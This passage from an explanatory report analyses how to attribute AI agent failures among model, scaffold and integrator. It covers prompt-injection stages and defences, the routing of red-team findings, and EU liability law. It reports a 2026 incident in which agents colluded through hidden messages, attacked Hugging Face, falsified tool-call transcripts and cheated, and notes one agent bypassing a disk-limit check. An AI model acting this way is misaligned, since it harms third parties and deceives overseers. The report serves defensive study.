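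Another model dropped by more than 29 points, from 52.6% to 8.4%, in OpenCode, which couldn't parse its tool requests. Its base model, without fine-tuning, scored higher there, at 18.4%. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates the gap, since base models vary less between scaffolds. Base models do vary less in percentage points, but one fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a larger proportional loss than the one in the table.

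The dependence also appears in a system that improved its scaffold and model together. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned version of its model solved 24.7% of a set of coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. The agent ended 155 attempts without producing any repair in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 64 in its own scaffold.

An integrator can test for this kind of dependence without retraining the model. It can reorder the fields in a tool result or rename the tools, keeping the correct action the same, and check whether the failure rate changes. If it does, the integrator can still report how this model, as trained, behaves in this scaffold. That is usually what a firm that rents its model needs to know, but a provider choosing a scaffold for its next model needs to compare the results after training.

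### Scaffold functions on the provider's servers

Providers now run some of the scaffold on their own servers, so an integrator that rents "the model" may get part of the scaffold with it.

Compaction, which shortens an agent's history, is the clearest case. OpenAI can do this on its own servers mid-response, once the context passes a length the integrator sets. The integrator gets back an encrypted item, as in Codex. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes three options for integrators: request a summary when they want one, let the service write it at a set length, or run their own summariser. In the first two cases, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers, and an integrator who requests one can replace the default instructions. The same function can therefore belong to either the model provider or the integrator, depending on a setting.

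Other parts of the scaffold have moved too:

- The service described in Anthropic's *Context editing* can delete the oldest tool results before the text reaches the model.
- Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which the integrator's application runs, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs.
- When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds a special system prompt. A 2025 version of the documentation from Anthropic includes the template, which wraps the integrator's own prompt and tool definitions in further instructions.
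- A provider may send a request to a different model. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's monitors rerouted Codex requests that looked like suspicious hacking to an older model, GPT-5.2. For some requests, OpenAI runs extra safety checks and offers a retry on a faster model that may be less capable.

Much of what this hides from an integrator has a definite answer that the integrator doesn't know. If an encrypted summary turned the forged note into "refund approved", the software firm can't see that, but OpenAI presumably could. Rerouting is easier to check because, as Vaughan notes, the response log records which model answered. A firm that saves this record with every run can find out whether the failed tickets went to a different model.

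Even after both companies have seen all the evidence, they can still disagree about whether "the model" failed, because the term has more than one meaning. If the provider's summary lost the source of the note, "the model failed" is true when "the model" means the service that the firm rents, and false when it means the trained network that read the summary. The companies can avoid the argument by naming the function that failed and who ran it, as in "the provider's compaction step dropped the source of the claim".

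When a function can run on either the provider's side or the integrator's, moving it is a good test. An evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports both its own compaction and the provider's, so a team can run the same agent with each. If a function can't be moved or switched off, a team comparing runs can trace the failure only to the service as a whole. The refund tool's approval check doesn't have this problem, because it runs in the integrator's own code. OpenAI likewise treats an application's review of its tool calls as separate from the safeguards on OpenAI's side.

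### Whether Shapley values settle the matter

Someone might object that all of these questions are well-posed, because the Shapley value always gives an answer and no other way of dividing the total has all its properties.

The Shapley value's properties help only after someone has decided what counts as a component and what its absence means. Suppose an agent handles 90 of 100 refunds correctly, and would handle none if either the model or the scaffold were removed. Each gets a Shapley value of 45. The split is even for any agent that needs both parts, however good or bad either part is.

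If we count the scaffold's instructions and tools as separate components, both of them necessary, then the model, the instructions and the tools get 30 each, and the scaffold's total rises to 60. If we count all six of the scaffold's interfaces separately and the agent needs every one, the model's value falls to about 13, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Redundant faults have the same problem. *MeClear* proves that each of $r$ redundant memories gets $-\Delta/r$. If the agent has saved one false note and the customer's message repeats it, the note and the message each get half the harm. If the agent has saved the note twice, its memory gets two thirds of the harm.

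The formula also uses the empty set as its baseline. That makes sense for memories, because an agent can answer a question without any, but without a model and a scaffold there is no agent to measure. A team can use last month's model and scaffold as the baseline instead, but the values will then be meaningful only relative to that choice.

Estimated values can suggest differences that don't exist. In one *MeClear* example, two planted memories paraphrase the same false claim about how some dogs reacted to snow, and either one alone lowers the score from 1 to 0. Their estimated values were −0.281 and −0.156. These estimates come from 16 random orders and also depend on the other memories in the context, so they don't show that the first memory is nearly twice as harmful.

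Yang and colleagues use the values more modestly, to choose which memories to delete. Relying on a convention does no harm there, because they check whether the deletion helped by rerunning the agent. It becomes a problem when a provider and an integrator treat 45 and 45 as a measurement of how much of the loss each one caused.

### What to report instead

A useful report on a failure can leave out the overall verdict. It needs to identify the configuration, state what the team compared it with, and list the changes that would each have been enough. "Enough" needs a threshold. For the lamp refund, with the replay results imagined earlier and a threshold of at most 2 wrong payments in 100 continuations, the report could look like this:

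| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The model named in the response log, the scaffold version, the settings, and any functions the provider ran |
| Comparison | 100 continuations from just before the refund plan, which led to 40 wrong payments with nothing changed |
| Changes that were each enough | An approval check in the refund tool (0 wrong payments); the named alternative model (2) |
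| Change that helped but was not enough | Labelling the forged paragraph as the customer's words (6) |
| Not established | Whether the alternative model would do as well in another scaffold |

If the order record had also carried the false "exception approved" mark, changing the model alone would not have prevented the failure. The report should then list the smallest combinations of changes that would have prevented it, such as replacing the model and correcting the record, and state that neither change was enough by itself.

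## Deciding who should receive a red-team finding

A report that lists several changes, each enough to prevent a failure, still has to reach someone who can make one of them. This is especially important for findings from red-teamers, who are authorized to attack a product to find its weaknesses, because a criminal may find the same weakness while the report is with someone who can't fix it.

If a red-teamer gets a $180 refund by sending the shop's agent a forged approval note, the finding shows that this combination of model, scaffold and payment system can pay a forger. It doesn't show that the model would make the same mistake in another product, or that a different model would have avoided it here.

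### Four stages of a prompt injection

Planted text does harm only if it reaches the model's context, the model follows it, the scaffold permits the resulting action, and nobody stops or reverses the damage. Each stage depends on the one before, so the chance of harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches}) \cdot P(\text{follows} \mid \text{reaches}) \cdot P(\text{permits} \mid \text{follows}) \cdot P(\text{harm} \mid \text{permits}).$$

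If every forged note reaches the context, the model requests a refund for 40% of them, the refund tool accepts every request, and the shop cancels a quarter of the payments in time, then the forger collects on 30% of the notes ($1 \times 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.75$). Reducing any of the four factors to zero stops the attack, so several companies may be able to fix the same finding. One may be a tool maker, which sells ready-made tools that integrators plug into their agents.

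| Stage | In the refund case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the context | The scaffold includes the customer's note | The integrator, or a tool maker whose tool returns the text |
| The model follows it | The model requests a refund | The provider, by training; the integrator, by changing the prompt or the model |
| The scaffold permits the action | The refund tool accepts the request | The integrator, or the maker of the refund tool |
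| Harm results | The money leaves and nobody recovers it | The integrator, the shop and the payment service, through delays, limits and reversals |

*LivePI* (2026) puts checks at three points in the scaffold: before the model reads the prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns. It describes the second as the last chance to prevent a side effect. Some attacks need more than four stages, for instance when an agent first stores planted text in its memory. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), known attacks have grown from two stages to as many as five.

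Published success rates can measure different stages of an attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the planted text influences the agent's actions or decisions, but not if the model merely notices or quotes it. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the forbidden effect occurred. If planted text led an agent to request a refund but the tool rejected the request, the attack would probably count as a success in *INFUSE* but not in *ActBench*. A red-teamer should therefore record how far each attempt got.

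The red-teamer has to check the requested action and its arguments, as well as whether the model recognised the note as the customer's. *MetaPI* (2026) describes agents that can identify text as external and still act on a malicious value inside it. The refund agent might likewise write "the customer claims an exception" and then pay the amount the customer named.

An attack can also do harm without the model following any planted instruction. In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the path of a compressed archive that expands to far more data than it declares. In 32 of 42 pairings of model and scaffold, opening it used more than the 4 MiB of disk space the researchers allowed, and in 26 of those it exceeded the limit before the model had seen any of the contents. The agents didn't know about the limit, and archives that declared their true size exceeded it just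 as often, so the results mostly show that agents open whatever they receive. But training a model to resist planted instructions wouldn't help here, because the archive contained none.

### Experiments that separate the model from the defences

*AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers a common set of 97 tasks and 629 security tests for comparing models and defences. Its attacks were fairly simple, as the paper acknowledges. Later experiments use stronger attacks, and some change only the model or only the scaffold.

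Yao and colleagues ran 15 models in OpenClaw on 300 attacks, three times each. The attacks succeeded in 10.1% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 94.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On harmless versions of the same tasks, Opus met 94% of the requirements and DeepSeek met 92%, so doing less work doesn't explain Opus's lower rate.

They then kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro and tried six scaffolds. The attack success rate ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%, and Yao and colleagues conclude that scaffold controls don't compensate for a model that acts on untrusted text. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compared the scaffolds using only the most vulnerable of the 15 models. The scaffold also mattered a great deal for some attacks. On a scale where 1 means the attack achieved all its aims, attacks that planted false memories averaged from 0.24 to 0.98, depending on the scaffold. Attacks that tricked the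 agent into calling the wrong tool averaged at least 0.91 in all six scaffolds.

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger scaffold effect. They repeated 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in mini-SWE-agent, using the same model in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again.

This probably overstates the protection. The researchers selected attacks that had already worked once, and some of those would have failed on a plain rerun in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-4o mini, which accounts for over half the cases, completed only 21% of its tasks in Claude Code and 14% in Codex CLI, so it may often have gone wrong before the attack could take effect. Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed 62% of its tasks in Claude Code, where 36% of the attacks on it worked again.

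Changing which agent has which tools can have a clearer effect. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) kept the model and prompts but divided the tools between two agents, so that the agent that reads incoming email can't send any. Of 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent, 2 still worked. These attacks, too, had worked once and could have failed on a rerun by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have.

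Defences can make an agent less useful. The table combines results from two 2026 papers. *AutoDojo* tested the filter PIGuard. *The Devil is in the Context* tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find planted text, and CaMeL, which restricts how untrusted data can affect the agent's actions.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
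|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PIGuard | under 10%, 0% | 89.5%, 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | PromptArmor | 45%, 12.5% | 70%, 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | CaMeL | 45%, 5% | 70%, 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 25%, 5% | 35%, 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 25%, 2.5% | 35%, 25% |

The first row gives task completion without an attack, and the other rows give it during attacks. PIGuard's 0% applies only to a fixed set of attacks. When AutoDojo generated new ones, 8.2% got through. The other rows are based on 40 cases each, so the two defences for Llama differ by one successful attack. PromptArmor uses the model under test to look for planted text, so swapping GPT-4o mini for Llama changes the defence as well as the agent.

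An integrator's repair can work very differently depending on the provider's model. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about planted instructions to the prompts of five models, on tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, but task completion rose by 42 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 points with Gemma 3 12B.

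Checks in ordinary code depend less on the model. Qin and colleagues built an archive tool that counts the bytes as it extracts them and stops at the limit. All 28 runs of one task exceeded the limit without the tool, but no extraction that went through it did, and the agents using it finished 25 of the 28 tasks. One agent got around the tool by calling another extractor by its full file path, so the check works best where the agent has no other way to open an archive.

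*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast when an automated attacker kept revising its attempts to extract confidential information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds, while nothing leaked through an output filter in 15,000 attacks. A filter can search a reply for a known secret, but code can't distinguish a wrongful refund from a proper one unless it also checks the approval record.

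Comparisons of finished products are less useful for deciding who should receive a finding. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), one set of attacks succeeded 65% of the time against Codex and 26.7% against Claude Code. Each product ran its own company's models, so the gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. *HarnessSafe* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring each pairing of model and scaffold as a unit, then separately varying the model inside Claude Code.

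### Counting where successful attacks came from

Red-team summaries often list the channels that delivered the successful attacks, such as web pages, files or tool results. Whoever controls the most common channel is not necessarily the right person to receive the finding.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this can go wrong with the ActBench data. Online services delivered about 85% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in about 85% of the tasks. By the researchers' counts, attacks succeeded in 57.9% of runs through service responses and 56.5% of runs through all other channels.

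A fairer comparison would use only runs in which the model saw the planted text. Among runs where the researchers could locate the moment it did, 58.5% of attacks through services succeeded and 65.8% of the others, which reverses the order. They could locate that moment in 96.7% of the service runs but only 69.3% of the others. They had set a minimum of 70% before looking at the outcomes, so they rejected the comparison. The other channels (files, memory and tool descriptions) had 12 to 15 tasks each, too few to analyse separately.

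If a red-teamer makes 850 of 1,000 attempts through order records, most of the successes will probably come through order records too. The report should give the number of attempts and successes for each channel.

### A routing procedure

A red-teamer or the integrator's own staff can find the right recipients with a few tests, using a copy of the payment system:

1. Reproduce the attack in the product. Run the same ticket many times, along with a version that has no forged note and one that staff really approved.
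2. Test the model in a minimal scaffold. Give it the refund policy, the ticket and a stub refund tool that records requests without paying.
3. Test other models in the product, with everything else unchanged.
4. Call the tool directly, without a model, using the request that caused the harm.
5. Send the finding to everyone who could fix a fault that the tests exposed.

For the refund, 100 attempts at each test might give these results:

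| Test | Refund requests | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Product as sold | 40 | 40 |
| Present model in a minimal scaffold | 35 | None possible |
| Another model in the product | 2 | 2 |
| Refund tool called directly, with no approval on file | 100, made by the tester | 100 |

The provider should receive this finding because its model follows the forged note even outside the product, and another model rarely does. The integrator should receive it too, because its tool issues refunds without approval. If the integrator bought that tool from a company that advertises an approval check, that company should receive the finding as well. The integrator should hear first, since it can add a check or switch off automatic refunds long before the provider can release a retrained model.

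Other results would lead to different recipients:

| What the tests show | Who should receive the finding |
|---|---|
| The attack fails in the minimal scaffold but works in the product with most models | The integrator |
| It works only with this model in this product | The integrator and the provider |
| The tool does harm on an ordinary request, without a model | The tool maker and the integrators that use the tool |
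| It works with most models, in the product and in the minimal scaffold | The integrator, every affected provider and a coordinating body |

A model can pass the minimal test and still be at fault. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, scores only the model's first reply to an attack. This makes models easy to compare, but a model that refuses at first might still comply after a long conversation or a bad summary. If the minimal test gave 1 request instead of 35, the next step would be to add parts of the product's scaffold one at a time, starting with compaction.

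The companies may still disagree about who should act. The provider could say that nobody should let a language model make payments without a check in code. The integrator could reply that it can't write a check for every trick, and that it chose this model because the provider advertised resistance to planted instructions. The results support both arguments. When a Codex user and an OpenAI developer disagreed over whether to change the scaffold or the model to prevent files from being overwritten, OpenAI could have made either change. Here each company controls only one of the repairs, so if each leaves the finding to the other, the problem may go unfixed.

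### What the report should contain

| Item | In the refund report |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model named in the response log, the scaffold version, the dates and how the product reaches the model |
| Prompts | The system prompt, the settings and the exact text of the forged note |
| Tool definitions | The refund tool's description and arguments, and the version of its code |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could pay without a person, and up to what amount |
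| Attempts | 40 payments in 100 attempts, with the failures and any revisions to the note |
| Trajectory | Contexts, model outputs, tool calls and results, up to the payment |

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, which for Claude could be Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or soon will, but only two of the forms include this question.

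Outside red-teamers usually can't see the system prompt, the tool code or the permissions. They can report the note, the replies and the number of attempts, and the integrator can add the rest. The integrator should remove customers' personal data before forwarding the finding to the provider.

Longer forms discourage people from reporting, so Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Questions about malicious use, for example, appear only when such use is plausible.

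### What bounty programmes accept

Some companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the rules of these bounty programmes influence where findings go. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety programme that accepts reports of prompt injection by third parties (OpenAI, 2026). The planted text must hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other "depending on scope and ownership".

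The forged note works 40% of the time, so it would not meet the 50% rule even if the shop's agent were an OpenAI product. A tester who ran only 10 trials could wrongly conclude that it does, because an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least 5 times in 10. It has only about a 3% chance of working at least 50 times in 100. An attack with a success rate well below 50% can still cost a shop a lot of money if forgers can keep trying.

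Google's AI bug bounty rules seem contradictory at first. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among the qualifying flaws, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker.

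This is probably because Google pays for the harmful action or leak, not for merely getting a model to say something it shouldn't. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope, while content violations were handled elsewhere. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* asks people to report content problems through the feedback function inside each product. That function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and train the model.

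Anthropic's form on HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, accepts vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems and allows anonymous reports, according to Longpre and colleagues. The OpenAI and Google forms they surveyed also cover only each company's own systems. A model provider's form may therefore not cover a flaw in a refund agent that another firm built on the provider's model, even if the model is partly at fault. The red-teamer can still report the flaw to the integrator, or to a body that accepts reports about any system, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

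### Flaws that affect many products

If a forged note works because of how the model reads internal memos, it may work on every agent that uses that model, and perhaps on other models too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do without adaptation.

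The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full data. The public received 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

Most individual reporters have to get a finding to each affected developer themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a widespread flaw may have to fill in a different form for each company. Their system, FLARE-AI, can send one report to whichever developers, security agencies and incident databases the reporter chooses. It doesn't yet handle flaws that pass from a model to the products built on it, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

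Notifying more people increases the risk that details leak before anyone has fixed the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of reports could attract attackers. These risks are a good reason to limit what each recipient gets. The provider needs the forged note and the model's outputs, but not the shop's customer records or payment system details.

Attributing a failure to the model or to the scaffold is a weak reason to notify only one company. Suppose a forged note tricks a shop's agent into issuing refunds. If only the model provider hears about it, the shop may keep paying forgers until a better model arrives. If only the integrator hears, it can add an approval check to its refund tool, but other firms that use the same model won't know that they need one.

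## Legal and contractual responsibility of providers and integrators

The routing tests pointed to both the provider's model and the software firm's refund tool. Which company should compensate the shop also depends on what each one controlled, promised, knew and should have foreseen.

| Ground | Counts against the provider | Counts against the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the provider can retrain the model | The firm let the agent pay without a person |
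| Knowledge | The provider's own tests showed the model obeying forged notes | The firm had seen such payments and left the tool unchanged |
| Foreseeability | The provider sold the model for customer service, where strangers write the messages | Forged approvals are a familiar trick |
| Promises | The provider advertised resistance to planted instructions | The firm told the shop that staff would approve large refunds |

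The test results do not depend on these facts. In the minimal scaffold, the model follows 35% of forged notes whether the provider hid that figure or disclosed it prominently in its documentation, but a firm that had read the figure would have a much weaker complaint.

### Arguments for each allocation

Making the provider pay for the model's mistakes gives it a reason to retrain the model, which could protect thousands of products. The provider also has test results and training records that its customers can't see. If it never pays, each integrator has to discover the same weakness and build its own defence.

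The argument for making the integrator pay is that the integrator chose what the agent could do. The provider doesn't know which of its customers' agents can move money, or where each shop records approvals. This argument seems stronger for the lamp refund to the extent that staff approval of an exception is a fact about the shop's records, which training can't teach the model. It is weaker when the failure happened where the integrator can't look, such as in an encrypted summary written on the provider's servers.

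Making both the provider and the integrator liable spares the victim from having to prove whose part failed. Victims rarely have the logs to prove this, and the question may have no single answer. Shared liability also leaves both companies with a reason to take care. The usual objection is that the richer company ends up paying for the other's carelessness. It can try to recover the money from the other company afterwards, which reopens the dispute over attribution, but between two companies that have most of the evidence.

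### What the AI Act requires companies to tell each other

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" for two roles. The company that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of the model, and the software firm that builds the refund agent is the provider of an AI system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that these can be different companies and that both roles carry duties.

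Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required model providers to give documentation to the firms that build on their models. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*, 2024). It must at least cover how the model interacts with outside software and how much text it can take in (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XII*). Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

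Future of Life Institute's *Article 53* places evaluation results in separate documentation that the provider gives to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. The software firm may therefore learn that a model sometimes obeys planted instructions, but not how often.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning a model moves the model provider's duties to the integrator only in exceptional cases. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

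The rules that make a company the provider of someone else's system cover only high-risk uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But if the shop starts using it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, because it has changed the system's purpose. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

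The software firm would then stop being the provider of that particular system, but it would have to help the shop. Since an amendment in July 2026, the article has spelled out what this help includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to check compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- technical access for testing and validation.

The firm does not have these duties if it clearly stated, for instance in its product terms, that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

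The shop would also need written agreements with the suppliers of its model, tools and other components, setting out the information and technical access it will get. The amended text names AI models explicitly. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

None of this helps a shop yet, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, the software firm gets failure data mainly by asking for it in the contract.

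### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. Member states must write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

The shop could not recover its $180 under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover money that a company pays to a forger. The shop has to rely on its contract with the software firm or on other national law.

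A small change to the example would bring it within the directive. Suppose the shop sells digital photo frames, its agent manages customers' online albums, and a forged message makes the agent delete one customer's family photos. The customer could then claim against several companies:

- The software firm is the manufacturer of the agent.
- The shop also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on the agent and presents itself as the maker.
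- The model provider is liable as a component manufacturer if the model was defective and made the agent defective. If the provider is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too.

The customer can claim the full loss from any liable company, and that company can then pursue the others under national law. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the customer receives, but it can affect who finally bears the loss. For example, an integrator can agree not to pursue a very small supplier of a software component.

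The forger's role in the loss doesn't reduce the companies' liability either, although Hart and Honoré would usually name the forger as the cause. The customer's fault can reduce that liability.

Experiments on the model and the scaffold matter most for the component maker's defence. A model provider isn't liable if it proves that the defect comes from the agent's design or the integrator's instructions. The provider could point out that the album tool deleted photos without asking the owner. The integrator could answer with a test in which the model also follows forged messages in a minimal scaffold.

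If swapping in another model reduces the runs that delete the photos from 40 in 100 to 2 in 100, the original model clearly contributed to the deletions. But the swap doesn't prove a defect, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The customer has to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, the products it connects to and any cybersecurity requirements.

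A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market, but not if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An integrator that switches its agent to a new model therefore can't escape liability for resulting defects by showing that the agent was safe when first sold.

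### Evidence and presumptions

The customer usually has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With an agent, that could require contexts, tool code and version records that the customer has never seen. A court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the customer has made a plausible case. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

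If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, and the customer shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must also presume that defect or link. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

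The companies may be liable in court even when engineers can't establish the cause of a failure and so blame nobody, because the companies have to rebut the presumption. A firm that kept no logs has none to disclose, but it also has little evidence for a rebuttal.

### Blaming the AI in court

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. It may, for example, be able to argue that the integrator removed an approval check.

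In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special law. The airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. The chatbot only gave information, though, and the case was about the company that deployed it, not the maker of any model.

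In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case, the family of a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A federal judge let the claim proceed in May 2025, but that ruling doesn't establish when a model supplier is liable.

### One company as provider and integrator

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the scaffold and run the test, so the incident shows how explanations of a failure can differ even when one company did all three.

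Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in the attack. The agents' instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope.

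Some of the evidence points to the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rising rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model. Training reinforced the cheating. A few agents that found the messages refused to join, so the conditions didn't produce the same result in every run.

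Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures don't give how many agents ran on each model, so they don't show that the research model was more likely to join the attack. If 95% of all agents in the test used the research model, agents on both models would have joined at the same rate.

Other evidence points to the test conditions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Wijk and colleagues also conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But earlier models had failed the same tasks, apparently without attacking another company, so impossible tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

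OpenAI also ran something close to a scaffold swap. In a later evaluation, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI doesn't name the model, give the underlying rates or separate the scaffold's effect from the prompt's. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but monitoring was not running on this test, and the current version includes improvements made since.

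Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" because this treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. He points out that security staff had noticed the messages weeks earlier and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the people who led a later security response didn't know about the messages. This raises the question of whether a company counts as knowing something, for the purpose of assigning responsibility, when only some of its teams know it.

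Singh's argument holds whichever technical explanation is right. OpenAI controlled both the training and the test, so responsibility doesn't shift to anyone else if the cause lies in one rather than the other. The right fix does depend on the cause. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and OpenAI is changing both its training and its controls. If another company had rented the model and run the test without the usual safeguards, the same evidence would have led to a dispute between the two companies over who was responsible.

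### The European Commission's inquiry

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It was assessing replies to the information requests it had sent to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

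*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The main legal dispute is over whether the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing, as some lawyers argue, and not over models and scaffolds. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

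### Records that can show where a defect came from

For the software firm, most of the useful evidence is in its own systems, provided that it saved it:

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model named in each response, with the date and settings | Whether the failure followed a change of model | Integrator, if saved; provider |
| The exact context sent and the raw reply | Whether the forged note reached the model, and how it was labelled | Integrator |
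| Versions of the scaffold, prompts and tool code | Which checks were in place that day | Integrator; tool maker for bought tools |
| The requested action and the executed action | Whether the scaffold changed the model's request | Integrator; payment service |
| Encrypted reasoning and summaries, and any rerouting | What happened on the provider's servers | Provider, in readable form |
| Training data and internal test results | How the behaviour arose, and what the provider knew | Provider |
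| Documentation, warnings and contract terms in force | What each company promised and disclosed | Both |

The agent must not be able to alter these records. In the Hugging Face incident, at least 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. A payment service's own log is useful partly because the agent can't write to it.

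The firm should also keep records for longer than debugging requires. Under the product liability directive, a customer has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation can last ten years.

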